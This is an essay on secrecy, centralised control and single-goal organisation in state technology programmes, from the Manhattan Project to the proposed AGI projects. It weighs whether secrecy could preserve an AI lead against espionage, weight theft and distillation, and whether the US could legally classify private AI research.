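# Secrecy, centralised control and single-goal organisation in national AI development programmes

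## The programmes compared, and how AI came to be likened to them

A national technology programme is a technology effort that a state starts, funds or directs for its own purposes. The definition covers both a wartime bomb laboratory and a trade ministry's computer project. It excludes research grants for questions that scientists choose themselves, and it excludes private companies unless a government steers what they build. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, through which the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

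That project combined three features. It was secret, in that the government deliberately withheld its purpose, methods and results, and hid its existence from most people. It had centralised control, meaning that one authority controlled money, people, facilities and main decisions. It also had single-goal organisation, meaning that all resources served one stated end state and there was a test for having reached it. A programme can have some of these features without the others. Apollo, the American Moon programme, had a goal as testable as building the bomb, but it was conducted publicly and its missions were shown on live television.

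| Programme | Dates | Sponsor | Stated aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | US Army | An atomic bomb, soon enough to end the war | First test in July 1945; bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 |
| Soviet atomic project | 1943–1949 (to the first test) | Soviet state; from August 1945 a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria | A Soviet atomic bomb | First test in August 1949 |
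| Apollo | 1961–1972 | NASA, the US space agency | A man on the Moon and safely back before the end of the 1960s | First landing in July 1969; six landings in all |
| China's bomb and satellite programmes | 1955–1970 | Communist Party leadership; from 1962 a special committee under Zhou Enlai | Nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite | Atomic test in 1964, hydrogen bomb in 1967, satellite in 1970 |
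| Fifth Generation computer project | 1982–1992 | Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry | Computers that reason over stored knowledge | Working prototypes, very little commercial use |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | DARPA, the US defence research agency | Machine intelligence, shown in military applications such as a self-driving vehicle | Useful advances in hardware and software, but not the machine intelligence DARPA had sought |

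A programme's start date is partly a matter of choice. Norris (2008), in *Lessons of the Manhattan Project*, dates the start of the American bomb effort to June 1942, but writes that it became an all-out crash project only when Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge on 17 September. Officials had been looking at uranium since 1939, roughly three years earlier, but in 1940 the effort was still a committee with very little money.

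### Why two disappointments are among the cases

The Fifth Generation project and Strategic Computing were state-funded AI programmes with ambitious aims, and neither delivered the reasoning machines its founders had promised. Anyone who wants to know whether organisation caused the success of the atomic bomb project also has to look at programmes that fell short, whatever their field.

If a single authority commanded every famous success, that would show only that all of those successes had central command. The more interesting question is what share of centrally commanded programmes succeeded, and whether they did better than programmes without central command. If S is success and C is central command, the quantity of interest is P(S | C) − P(S | not C), but a list of successes yields only P(C | S). The same list of four famous successes is consistent with a success rate of 100%, if states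 have run only those four centrally commanded programmes, and with a rate of 10%, if they have run forty and the other thirty-six failed.

Adding two failures does not fix this, since six hand-picked cases cannot be used to estimate a rate. The failures can disprove simple claims, such as the claim that a determined state with a budget and a bold objective will achieve it. Even then, they need careful interpretation. By 1942 physicists understood the fission chain reaction well enough to know roughly what they had to build, whereas in 1982 nobody knew which approach would lead to machine intelligence, or whether any would. The two AI programmes may have failed because the science was not ready, in which case putting a general in charge would not have saved them.

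Secrecy makes the sampling worse, because a secret programme that fails produces no explosion to reveal that it existed. Germany's wartime uranium work never produced a self-sustaining reactor or a bomb. Historians know as much as they do about it partly because Allied teams seized the scientists and their papers, and other failed programmes may have left no comparable evidence.

The Manhattan Project became a byword through the same kind of selection. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, set up a news alert for the project's name and reported in *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* (2012) that somebody called for a new one more or less every day. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein listed some of the proposed targets, including cancer, AIDS and solar power. George Cowan, a veteran of the project, told a symposium in 2006 that its name and "formula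 for success" had come to stand for achieving seemingly impossible national objectives (Cowan, *Nuclear Legacy*). Nobody calls for a new Fifth Generation project, although it was an AI project and in that respect a closer precedent for AI development.

### The phrase reaches AI

A modern AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model does well on its training data. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, which is why people worry about spies stealing them. Training compute is the total amount of calculation that training takes. It grows with the number of weights and the quantity of data, and the largest training runs need vast halls of specialised chips and enough electricity to power them. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

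Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defines it as AI with human-level cognitive abilities and reserves "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. There is no agreed test for AGI, which makes it harder to use as a programme's goal.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of the comparison in June 2024. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, is mainly a forecast. He predicts that people in Washington will start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether they need an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that some form of government project will exist by 2027 or 2028. He bases this on the slow start of the atomic bomb programme. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, an advisory committee formed but did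 little. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 to support his research, and for months in 1941 the American committee ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable. The government committed itself in full in December 1941, nine months before Norris's date for the crash effort. Aschenbrenner expects the same pattern for AI, with a long and clumsy delay followed by full commitment.

The chapter describes a looser arrangement than its label suggests, one that does not require literal nationalisation. The government's relationship with AI laboratories might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or the government might enter a joint venture with the laboratories and cloud companies, with the laboratories merging more or less voluntarily. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Situational Awareness concedes in a footnote that this arrangement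 would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

Five months later the phrase appeared in the top 2024 recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* quotes the commission's call for Congress to establish and fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The proposed measures were less dramatic than that description, consisting of multiyear contracting authority and money for private AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

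The proposal drew quick opposition. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, answered that "an AGI race is a suicide race", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the administration. The same piece recounts a March 2025 argument by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang that a state that openly seeks a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke its rivals into sabotage, including attacks on data centres. Openness matters a good deal in that argument, and the wartime project, unlike this proposal, did not begin with a published recommendation to Congress.

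In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the current AI race "Manhattan Project 2" while visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which grew out of one of the wartime project's sites. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) includes the remark among its examples. Wright was applying the name of a single organisation to a race among several companies and at least two countries. His department later made an even less precise comparison, posting on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN" (quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*).

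On 24 November 2025 Donald Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, an effort under the Energy Department to apply AI to science. In Common Dreams' paraphrase, the order describes the task as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Wright, in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), invoked both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The mission's stated aim, to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, is very different from the Commission's. Within twelve months, people had used the same comparison for a race for AGI and a plan to make laboratories more productive.

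### Urgency and organisation

The comparison causes confusion partly because speakers use it to make two separate claims. Some mean that AI is as big and as pressing as the bomb was. Others mean that the state should organise AI as it organised the bomb, with a single command, guarded sites and one objective. The claims are easily mixed up because the Manhattan Project fits both, and Norris summarises its gigantic scale and speed in the same sentence as its military management and great secrecy. Spending and pace are relevant to the claim about urgency, but the claim about organisation needs evidence of an actual chain of command, restrictions on people and information, and a goal whose completion could be checked.

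Wright's remarks and the Genesis order use the comparison to convey urgency, at least in their wording. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* is plainly about organisation, stressing that Army units built the secret cities and secured the facilities where the scientists worked. Aschenbrenner means both urgency and organisation. The Commission's phrase suggests organisation, but its contracting provisions mostly concern money. Others draw quite different lessons from the project. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons are about talent and steady research funding, and credits China with applying them.

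A person can accept the claim about urgency and reject the one about organisation. Trump's remarks in September 2026 expressed urgency but called for hardly any command structure. When a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face stricter regulation, he replied, as Common Dreams reports, that "whoever wins AI wins". He soon added that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president.

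Most critics dispute the claim about organisation. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that the principal actors, intellectual property and investment in AI are all private, so a government monopoly is already unachievable. An October 2026 article in Mint calls the two undertakings polar opposites because the government started and oversaw the whole atomic project and understood the science involved. Neither objection applies to an official who uses the comparison only to say that AI is urgent.

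Two other objections are harder to dismiss. CNAS (2025) argues that AI has no clear endpoint like a bomb or a Moon landing, and that the first country to have the most advanced models will not necessarily gain the lasting advantage. If so, the urgency is directed at the wrong goal. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), the historian Adam Tooze objects on grounds of political economy. He says that "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" drive today's dangerous technologies, and repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. The wartime government could stop what it had started at little economic cost. Comparing AI to the Manhattan Project tends to hide the question of whether any government now has enough control to do the same with AI.

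### Gibbons's objections, and what a defender can answer

Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who works on nuclear weapons, published a critique of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in September 2026. Gibbons thinks this comparison has displaced all the others, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials, and is misdirecting AI policy. She singles out command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself as badly under-examined parts of the comparison. She concludes that the US government needs room and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a framing meant to hurry it.

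Her argument about command is the most useful for judging centralised control. An American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, and the heads of frontier AI companies also make weighty decisions alone about which models to release. But a launch kills directly and within the hour, whereas a released model does its damage later, when other people use it for biological weapons, say, or attacks on infrastructure. Gibbons quotes two experts who say that nothing in the nuclear world compares to publicly releasing a general-purpose capability that users can keep improving. She keeps one part of the analogy, the warning about leaving so much to single individuals. Members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to launch first, most Americans are uneasy with sole authority, according to polls, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide.

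A defender has at least two replies. One is to accept the point about company heads and treat it as an argument for a government project. Situational Awareness gives the prospect of chief executives with unilateral command over superintelligence as a main reason for wanting such a project. This reply is fair but incomplete, because a government project could replace one unaccountable decision-maker with another, and Gibbons's example of a dangerous concentration of power is a president.

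The other reply is that an analogy can be useful without a close likeness. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance. She accepts the standard objections that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private actors do much of the research. But she finds that researchers often use the comparison in ways that do not depend on similarity, such as providing a vocabulary for rivalry between states, making radical proposals discussable, and drawing cautionary lessons. Toby Ord, for instance, concluded from Soviet espionage against the Manhattan Project that even Los Alamos-level security would not stop key AI ideas from leaking to rivals.

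This seems right as a defence of studying the bomb project, but it gives much less support to the recommendation to copy it. Hatz says that direct policy transfer would require a close similarity that these other uses do not need, and running AI as Groves ran the bomb project would be direct transfer. The recommendation also needs evidence that Groves's methods caused the project's success, which a single success cannot provide.

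## What secret programmes hid, and how long it stayed hidden

A government can hide that a technology programme exists, what it is for, how it works, what it has found and who works on it, or it can hide only some of these. In the early 1940s, for example, American physicists openly withheld their results. TIME reported that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, that American scientific publications were under "voluntary censorship", and that *The Physical Review* had so little left to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one.

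NASA hid very little about Apollo. President Kennedy announced the goal and the deadline to Congress in May 1961. NASA put its astronauts in front of the press, published the inquiry into the fire that killed three of them in 1967, and lent Moon rock to scientists abroad. Some engineering detail stayed restricted because Moon rockets and missiles have much in common. The Soviet Union was trying to land on the Moon in the same years but kept its programme largely secret, so the goal alone evidently did not determine how secret a programme had to be. The Soviet Union did not admit to the attempt until 1989, and it concealed the name of its chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, until he died in 1966.

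The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid all five, and even gave famous physicists false names (Niels Bohr travelled as Nicholas Baker). A project in Shenzhen to build chipmaking machines has reportedly revived the use of false names. Physicists had begun the secrecy before the Manhattan Project existed.

### Physicists try to keep quiet

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus. In a chain reaction, a neutron breaks up one nucleus, releasing more neutrons that break up more nuclei. Szilard saw that this could make a weapon, so he patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), pieced together what followed from letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists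 in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues suspected him of wanting money from the patent. They also thought the reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

Fission made the question of secrecy urgent. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, raised it with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi wanted to play down the unlikely possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard wanted to assume it would happen. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later send a cable asking him to hold back results. Two days afterwards Fermi also wrote to Joliot and said he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's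 group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia University had the same result by then. They sent it to *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority, and the group asked the journal to wait. At the end of March the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Authors would keep submitting papers so that the submission date secured their claim to the discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

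Prominent British physicists agreed to the proposal, as did Bohr, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. Joliot's group replied that the proposal was reasonable but late because an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium. Szilard answered that those particular neutrons were a harmless side effect and that the Americans concerned had promised to cooperate. On 7 April Joliot cabled that he wanted to publish immediately.

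Weart finds several motives for the French refusal. The French believed in open science, needed money to develop nuclear power, and expected to lose credit and funding if someone else broke the pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group were pushing for it, and a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded the French to join. Such a pact needs every capable laboratory to join, but each laboratory does best if it publishes while the others keep quiet.

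The French then published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. The paper helped to start state programmes in at least two countries, Germany and Britain, which were soon at war with each other. German physicists wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education and to the War Office, and in Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government.

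In February 1940 Szilard, still pressing for secrecy, submitted his own reactor calculations to *Physical Review* and asked the editor not to print them. He also suggested a fund to compensate young physicists for withholding papers they needed to build their careers. The government's uranium committee did nothing, and an admiral sitting in suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

That spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, so graphite could serve as a reactor's moderator, the material that slows neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but he complied when George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, asked too. German physicists later got the same measurement wrong and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Louis Turner at Princeton held back a paper that described,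 without his fully realising it, how to make plutonium, the easier of the two bomb materials to produce.

In June 1940 *Physical Review* nevertheless printed a Berkeley letter on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. Protests over the letter helped Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist, persuade editors to accept a system of review. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, an editor who doubted whether to print a paper sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to a small subcommittee on uranium and reported the verdict. The subcommittee was part of a larger committee that covered every field of possible military interest. The system had no legal force. Smyth judged it very successful, although war work soon absorbed so many physicists that hardly any papers came in.

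Smyth gives a simpler account than Weart. He counts Fermi among those who pressed for restriction without mentioning his objections, and attributes Joliot's refusal to a single letter in *Physical Review*.

It is hard to establish how much the silence achieved. Weart thinks that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Katja Grace, in a study of Szilard that Hatz reviews, credits him with limited or ambiguous success at best, though she thinks his efforts probably contributed to later censorship. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Soviet physicists openly published work on graphite and heavy water as moderators, and that the countries that could have used it seem not to have noticed. Soviet physicists did not find the neptunium letter until three years after its publication, when they knew from spies' reports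 on plutonium what to look for. Since the Germans seem to have overlooked the Soviet graphite work, they could have overlooked Fermi's too had he published it, although a paper by Fermi would have been harder to miss.

### Inside the fence

When Groves took command of the bomb project, he made secrecy systematic through compartmentalisation, giving each worker only the information their own task required. A spy in such a system can pass on only a fragment. According to the Nuclear Museum, supervisors also forbade workers to discuss their jobs with anyone else. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* describes billboards at all the sites that told people to leave behind whatever they had seen and heard there.

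Groves was equally strict about print, because he knew that intelligence services work largely by piecing together scraps of information. The blog post *Piecing together of bits of published information is a prime source* (2025) reproduces the rules from his memoir, which barred publishing anything that disclosed vital information or drew attention to any part of the project. It was most important to keep such material from readers who knew enough science to guess the rest.

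Scientists resented the system, which limited each of them to a fragment of the work. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where they designed the bombs, insisted on weekly colloquia at which senior staff could hear about one another's problems. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he wanted the laboratory to remain as much an academic community as possible. He partly succeeded, though the openness did not extend outside the laboratory. It let people solve hard problems together, but it also meant that a well-placed insider knew about much more than their own work.

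Ignorance nearly caused a disaster at Oak Ridge, where the project enriched uranium. The physicist Richard Feynman told the story in a lecture later published as *Los Alamos from Below*. Emilio Segrè, visiting from Los Alamos, saw workers moving containers of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the enriched material the same way. The Army had estimated how much enriched uranium a bomb needed and concluded that smaller amounts were safe. Nobody had told the plant's staff that water slows neutrons, so a far smaller quantity in solution can start a chain reaction and irradiate everyone nearby. Feynman inspected the stores and found dangerous quantities close together, some on opposite sides of the same wall.

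The Army objected to telling the staff why this mattered. Feynman replied, as Oppenheimer had instructed him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew how the material behaved. The Army gave way, and the engineers redesigned the plant. Feynman was a gifted storyteller recalling events some thirty years later, so he may have embellished the details. The mechanism is still plausible. People who do not know what a material is for cannot recognise a danger their instructions do not cover, and the people who could were a thousand miles away.

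The Soviet Union closed its secret nuclear towns more tightly than the United States did, and kept them closed longer. From 1946 its bomb designers worked at Sarov, a monastery town that disappeared from Soviet maps and was code-named Arzamas-16, after a city some distance away. The first plutonium complex, in the Urals, likewise took its name from Chelyabinsk. Residents lived behind fences and needed permission to come and go. When a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Urals complex in 1957 and contaminated a large area, the government did not acknowledge the accident until 1989. The American secret towns of Oak Ridge and Los Alamos opened in 1949 and 1957, but visitors still need a permit to enter Sarov.

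Secrecy in the Soviet programme was uneven, though. Its earlier laboratory was in Moscow, and Ord recounts how a physicist got lost on his first visit and asked some children for directions. One of them told him it was over the fence, where they were making the atomic bomb. Ord suggests that the Soviets, being behind, thought they had less to lose from spies.

### From the public, from Moscow

Groves knew that his scientists would disperse after the war and talk. He commissioned a public account so that everyone would know which facts they could discuss and which they would be prosecuted for revealing. The Smyth Report came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered isotope separation (sorting the fissile form of uranium from the common one), reactors and the making of plutonium. It left out implosion, the technique of squeezing a plutonium core with explosives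 until it detonates.

The first printing accidentally revealed one secret in a sentence on reactor poisoning, the build-up of by-products that absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The censors removed the sentence from the second printing. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the omission, and learned from it that the problem mattered.

Journal papers took longer to appear. Three leading physicists exchanged letters about when to release the wartime research, according to APS News (2024). *Physical Review* did not announce the discovery of plutonium until several months after a plutonium bomb had destroyed Nagasaki, according to karvind's *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, which cites the journal's history column.

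Congress made the wartime practice permanent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material and using that material for power, except what the government decides it can safely release. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it arises, whoever thinks of it, whereas ordinary classification begins when an official marks a document as classified. Lawyers came to call such information "born secret". The Act allowed the death penalty for the gravest disclosures.

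By then the Soviet Union had much of what the Act protected. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme, was already a Soviet source when he arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944, and he passed on detailed documents about the implosion bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, independently described the same bomb in October 1944. The spies wanted little or no money, and Soviet recruiters found that appealing to the good of the world worked better. Soviet intelligence eventually collected an estimated 10,000 typewritten pages. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (2023) points out that American security officers were tailing Oppenheimer in these years but missed the spying around them.

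The dates below, mostly from Ord's study, show how differently the same secrets fared with the public and with Moscow.

| Secret | Known inside the Allied programmes | Known to Soviet intelligence | Known to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| British finding that a uranium bomb was feasible | July 1941 | September 1941 | August 1945 |
| Plutonium from reactors can fuel a bomb | Early 1941 | March 1943 | August 1945 |
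| Implosion design | 1943–1944 | October 1944 | After 1945; not in the Smyth Report |

The public learned of the Manhattan Project when the US government chose to announce it, after the bombing of Hiroshima. Compartmentalisation kept the project secret from construction workers and newspaper readers, but not from Soviet intelligence, the one foreign service that made a serious effort to penetrate it. Withholding papers from journals also revealed something, because the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov inferred a bomb project from their absence.

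The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to Ord, common estimates are that espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, which would put a first test without spies in 1950 or 1951. The historian Richard Rhodes favours two years, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium through espionage in March 1943 and, in his view, would otherwise have learned about it in August 1945. The bombing of Nagasaki and the release of the Smyth Report both happened that month, so his estimate seems to assume that without spies the Soviets would have learned about plutonium only when the Americans revealed it.

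A country that knew how to build a bomb still needed ore, plants and a political decision to pay for them, and two comparisons suggest that lack of information was seldom the main thing holding the Soviets back. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year, nearly as much time as the lower estimate of what all the espionage saved. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos with official permission, did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviets.

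The fact that an atomic bomb could be built may have been a more important secret than any design, and nobody could have kept it after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Before then, a government had to risk enormous sums on a weapon that might prove impossible. Ord compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays but only some receive anything. Once Hiroshima showed that the weapon worked, the Soviets immediately expanded their programme.

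### Decisions made in the dark

Secrecy also kept information from the people who were supposed to be deciding policy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the failed attempt to put atomic energy under international authority after the war. Its clearest example is Groves's forecast that the American monopoly would last a long time, which he based partly on a belief that the Soviets lacked good uranium ore. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science, disagreed, as did Szilard, and they were closer to the truth. But the project's information rules kept them from contesting the forecast openly. Groves could answer critics by saying they hadn't seen what he had, and President Truman adopted his view.

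Secrecy also kept military planners from knowing the size of the American atomic stockpile. In January 1946 a planning committee listed 17 Soviet cities to bomb and assumed that the Air Corps would need 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained officially that Groves was denying them intelligence.

Secrecy can also help diplomacy, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge. The Oslo Accords and Nixon's approach to China both needed privacy from domestic hawks. More openness would not have guaranteed good public judgement either. In October 1947 about 60% of Americans thought the Soviets were already making atomic bombs in quantity, an error as large as Groves's but in the opposite direction. The case against secrecy is strongest where the rules prevented insiders with the right expertise and a legitimate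 role from correcting a mistake.

Secret research is also hard to supervise. *Secret Innovation*, a theoretical study in the journal *International Organization*, models a manager and a researcher who want exactly the same thing. Even then, the researcher may exploit secrecy, and the manager may choose not to look, although looking would take no resources and reveal everything. The study illustrates the model with two programmes from the early Cold War: the CIA's attempt at mind control, a notorious failure, and the first reconnaissance satellites, a great success. Lax supervision under secrecy therefore does not always end badly.

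### Would secrecy preserve a lead in AI?

The argument for secrecy in AI is roughly that a country that is ahead should hide its research so that its rivals stay behind. It would then have time to make its systems safe, or to use them to secure an advantage.

Suppose a rival would take time F to work out a result for itself and time K to obtain it through theft or leaks. Perfect secrecy then delays the rival by F − K if K is shorter than F, and otherwise not at all. The delay matters only if lacking the result was what held the rival back. A rival short of chips, as the Soviets were short of uranium, gains little from learning the result early.

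An AI programme has two main kinds of secret, a model's weights and the methods that produced them. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) puts weight files in the terabyte range, which would not stop someone with unrestricted access from copying them. A thief with enough computers to run the model would then have a finished product, whereas anyone who had the 10,000 pages in the atomic case still had to build reactors and bombs. The case for keeping weights secret is therefore stronger than the case for hiding bomb designs ever was.

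Methods are harder to keep secret. A training technique may be just an idea, which a researcher can explain over dinner or take to a new employer without smuggling out a disk.

Releasing a model weakens both kinds of protection. A rival can send a public model large numbers of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers, a technique known as distillation. This can copy much of the model's behaviour, though not its weights. OpenAI suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation from OpenAI's o1 to help build its R1 model. Researchers have also recovered parts of an OpenAI model by querying it. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND study on protecting weights, told AI Frontiers that nobody has a reliable way to rule out such extraction when a model is connected to the internet. A programme could keep its best model offline, but it would lose the revenue and most of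 the model's usefulness.

The RAND study defines five security levels, and the highest is meant to withstand the most capable state intelligence services, some of which can put more than a thousand people on an operation. Nevo says that most staff at an AI company could do their work without read access to a frontier model's full weights, so the harshest restrictions would fall on a small group and the others would not have to live on a closed site. That matters for recruitment. The policy researcher Dean Ball remarked that engineers whom the government sends to rural North Dakota will join a start-up instead.

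The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, most of whom knew nothing worth stealing. Restricting important secrets to a small group did not protect Los Alamos, because a few people who knew a great deal passed them on. A national AI programme would also find it difficult to screen its staff. By some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers come originally from China, and background checks on many of them might be impossible to complete. Ord's list of important atomic spies suggests that nationality is an unreliable guide to who will spy. The six people it names acted mostly from conviction. They include Americans, Britons and a German refugee, and none is described as a Soviet national.

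Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than a hundred specialists over a year for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI. They concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, and they write that until the laboratories are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". One researcher told them of a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of its work.

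Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence, because the sources are mostly anonymous and parts of the text are blacked out. A joke about spying is also not proof of it. Public cases, including that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, support the general worry. They do not show that every laboratory is compromised, or that the stolen material would let a rival catch up.

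Harris and Harris conclude that America should start building secure facilities immediately. Ord starts from a similar judgement about spies but draws almost the opposite lesson. He estimates from the atomic record that key ideas would leak within two months to two years, even from a project like Los Alamos. A country that relied on its lead and postponed safety research until development was nearly finished might find it had hardly any lead, so he wants safety research to proceed alongside development.

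Ord acknowledges that only the Soviets spied so successfully, and that they had unusual help from communist sympathisers in Britain and America. His range of two months to two years comes from one intelligence effort in one war. Defenders of secrecy can also argue that institutions have since improved their security. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, for example, the US National Security Agency began to require two people to approve sensitive actions and to monitor insiders for odd behaviour. Such measures protect model weights, which are stored on computers that can be guarded, much better than they protect ideas.

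The atomic record is mixed on whether rivals would find a secret unaided. Once they had heard of fission, Fermi, Joliot and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, so hiding that idea would have gained almost nothing. The secrets that held were an approach that clever people had overlooked and a delicate measurement. The American programme went about two years without considering fast neutrons, which a uranium bomb needs, until the British pointed them out, and the Germans never corrected their error about graphite.

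AI research probably contains both sorts. Rival groups train similar models on similar chips, and a public release shows everyone that a capability is possible, as Hiroshima did. Harris and Harris themselves call Chinese laboratories genuine contenders "even absent espionage", which seriously weakens the argument for secrecy. If Chinese researchers would soon reach the same results alone, then F is small, and no amount of security can produce a long delay.

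The argument is therefore strongest for the weights of an unreleased model, where theft would hand over years of work at once and few people need access. It is much weaker for methods. Any benefit must also be weighed against the drawbacks that Zaidi and Dafoe describe, some of which already exist at AI companies without a government project. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories were trying to crack down on staff suspected of talking to the government. Harris and Harris think that the Chinese Communist Party may at times know more about OpenAI's newest work than the US government does, which would mean that corporate secrecy is keeping information from regulators without stopping spies.

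### Can the government classify private AI research?

Most American AI research takes place in companies and universities, and the First Amendment limits how far the government can suppress it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a scheme that would let agencies classify AI findings as the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear ones. They doubt the scheme would survive a legal challenge, and their doubts are more telling because they think it is sound policy.

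The doctrine of prior restraint makes it hard for the US government to ban the publication of AI research. American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional, and are much more hostile to them than to penalties after publication. The government has to show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. It would struggle to meet that test with a general worry that a training method might one day help to create a dangerous system. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic AI research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.

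Mark and Scher expect weights to receive less protection as speech than algorithms. Their main precedent is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a researcher who wanted to publish encryption software that the government treated as a munition. A district court accepted that his software was speech. On their reading, the appeals court did not extend this to object code, the machine-readable form, because object code instructs a computer and communicates nothing to a human reader. Weights resemble object code in that respect. The ruling is not binding, and the question remains open. If they are right, the law would give the government most power over weights, which it can also guard physically, and least over ideas, which leak anyway.

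The constitutionality of Restricted Data is uncertain, so it does not prove that Congress can classify private thought. In 1979 the government won an order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had put it together from unclassified material and interviews. Other publications then printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the Supreme Court never ruled on whether information can be secret from the moment it is created. If a court hesitates to accept that rule for hydrogen bombs, it will need strong arguments to accept it for a method of training language models.

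Mark and Scher suggest that nuclear secrecy may be partly why few states have nuclear weapons and no terrorist group is known to have built one. The evidence for this is thin. Fissile material is extremely expensive to make, and separating uranium took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, so scarcity could explain most of this record. The equivalent barrier in AI would be advanced chips, which a government can restrict without censoring anyone.

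Classification would also need a new statute. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear information, and an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political weight under the major questions doctrine. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for model releases would survive constitutional challenge more easily than a ban on publishing research, but they doubt agency rule-making could keep up with the field.

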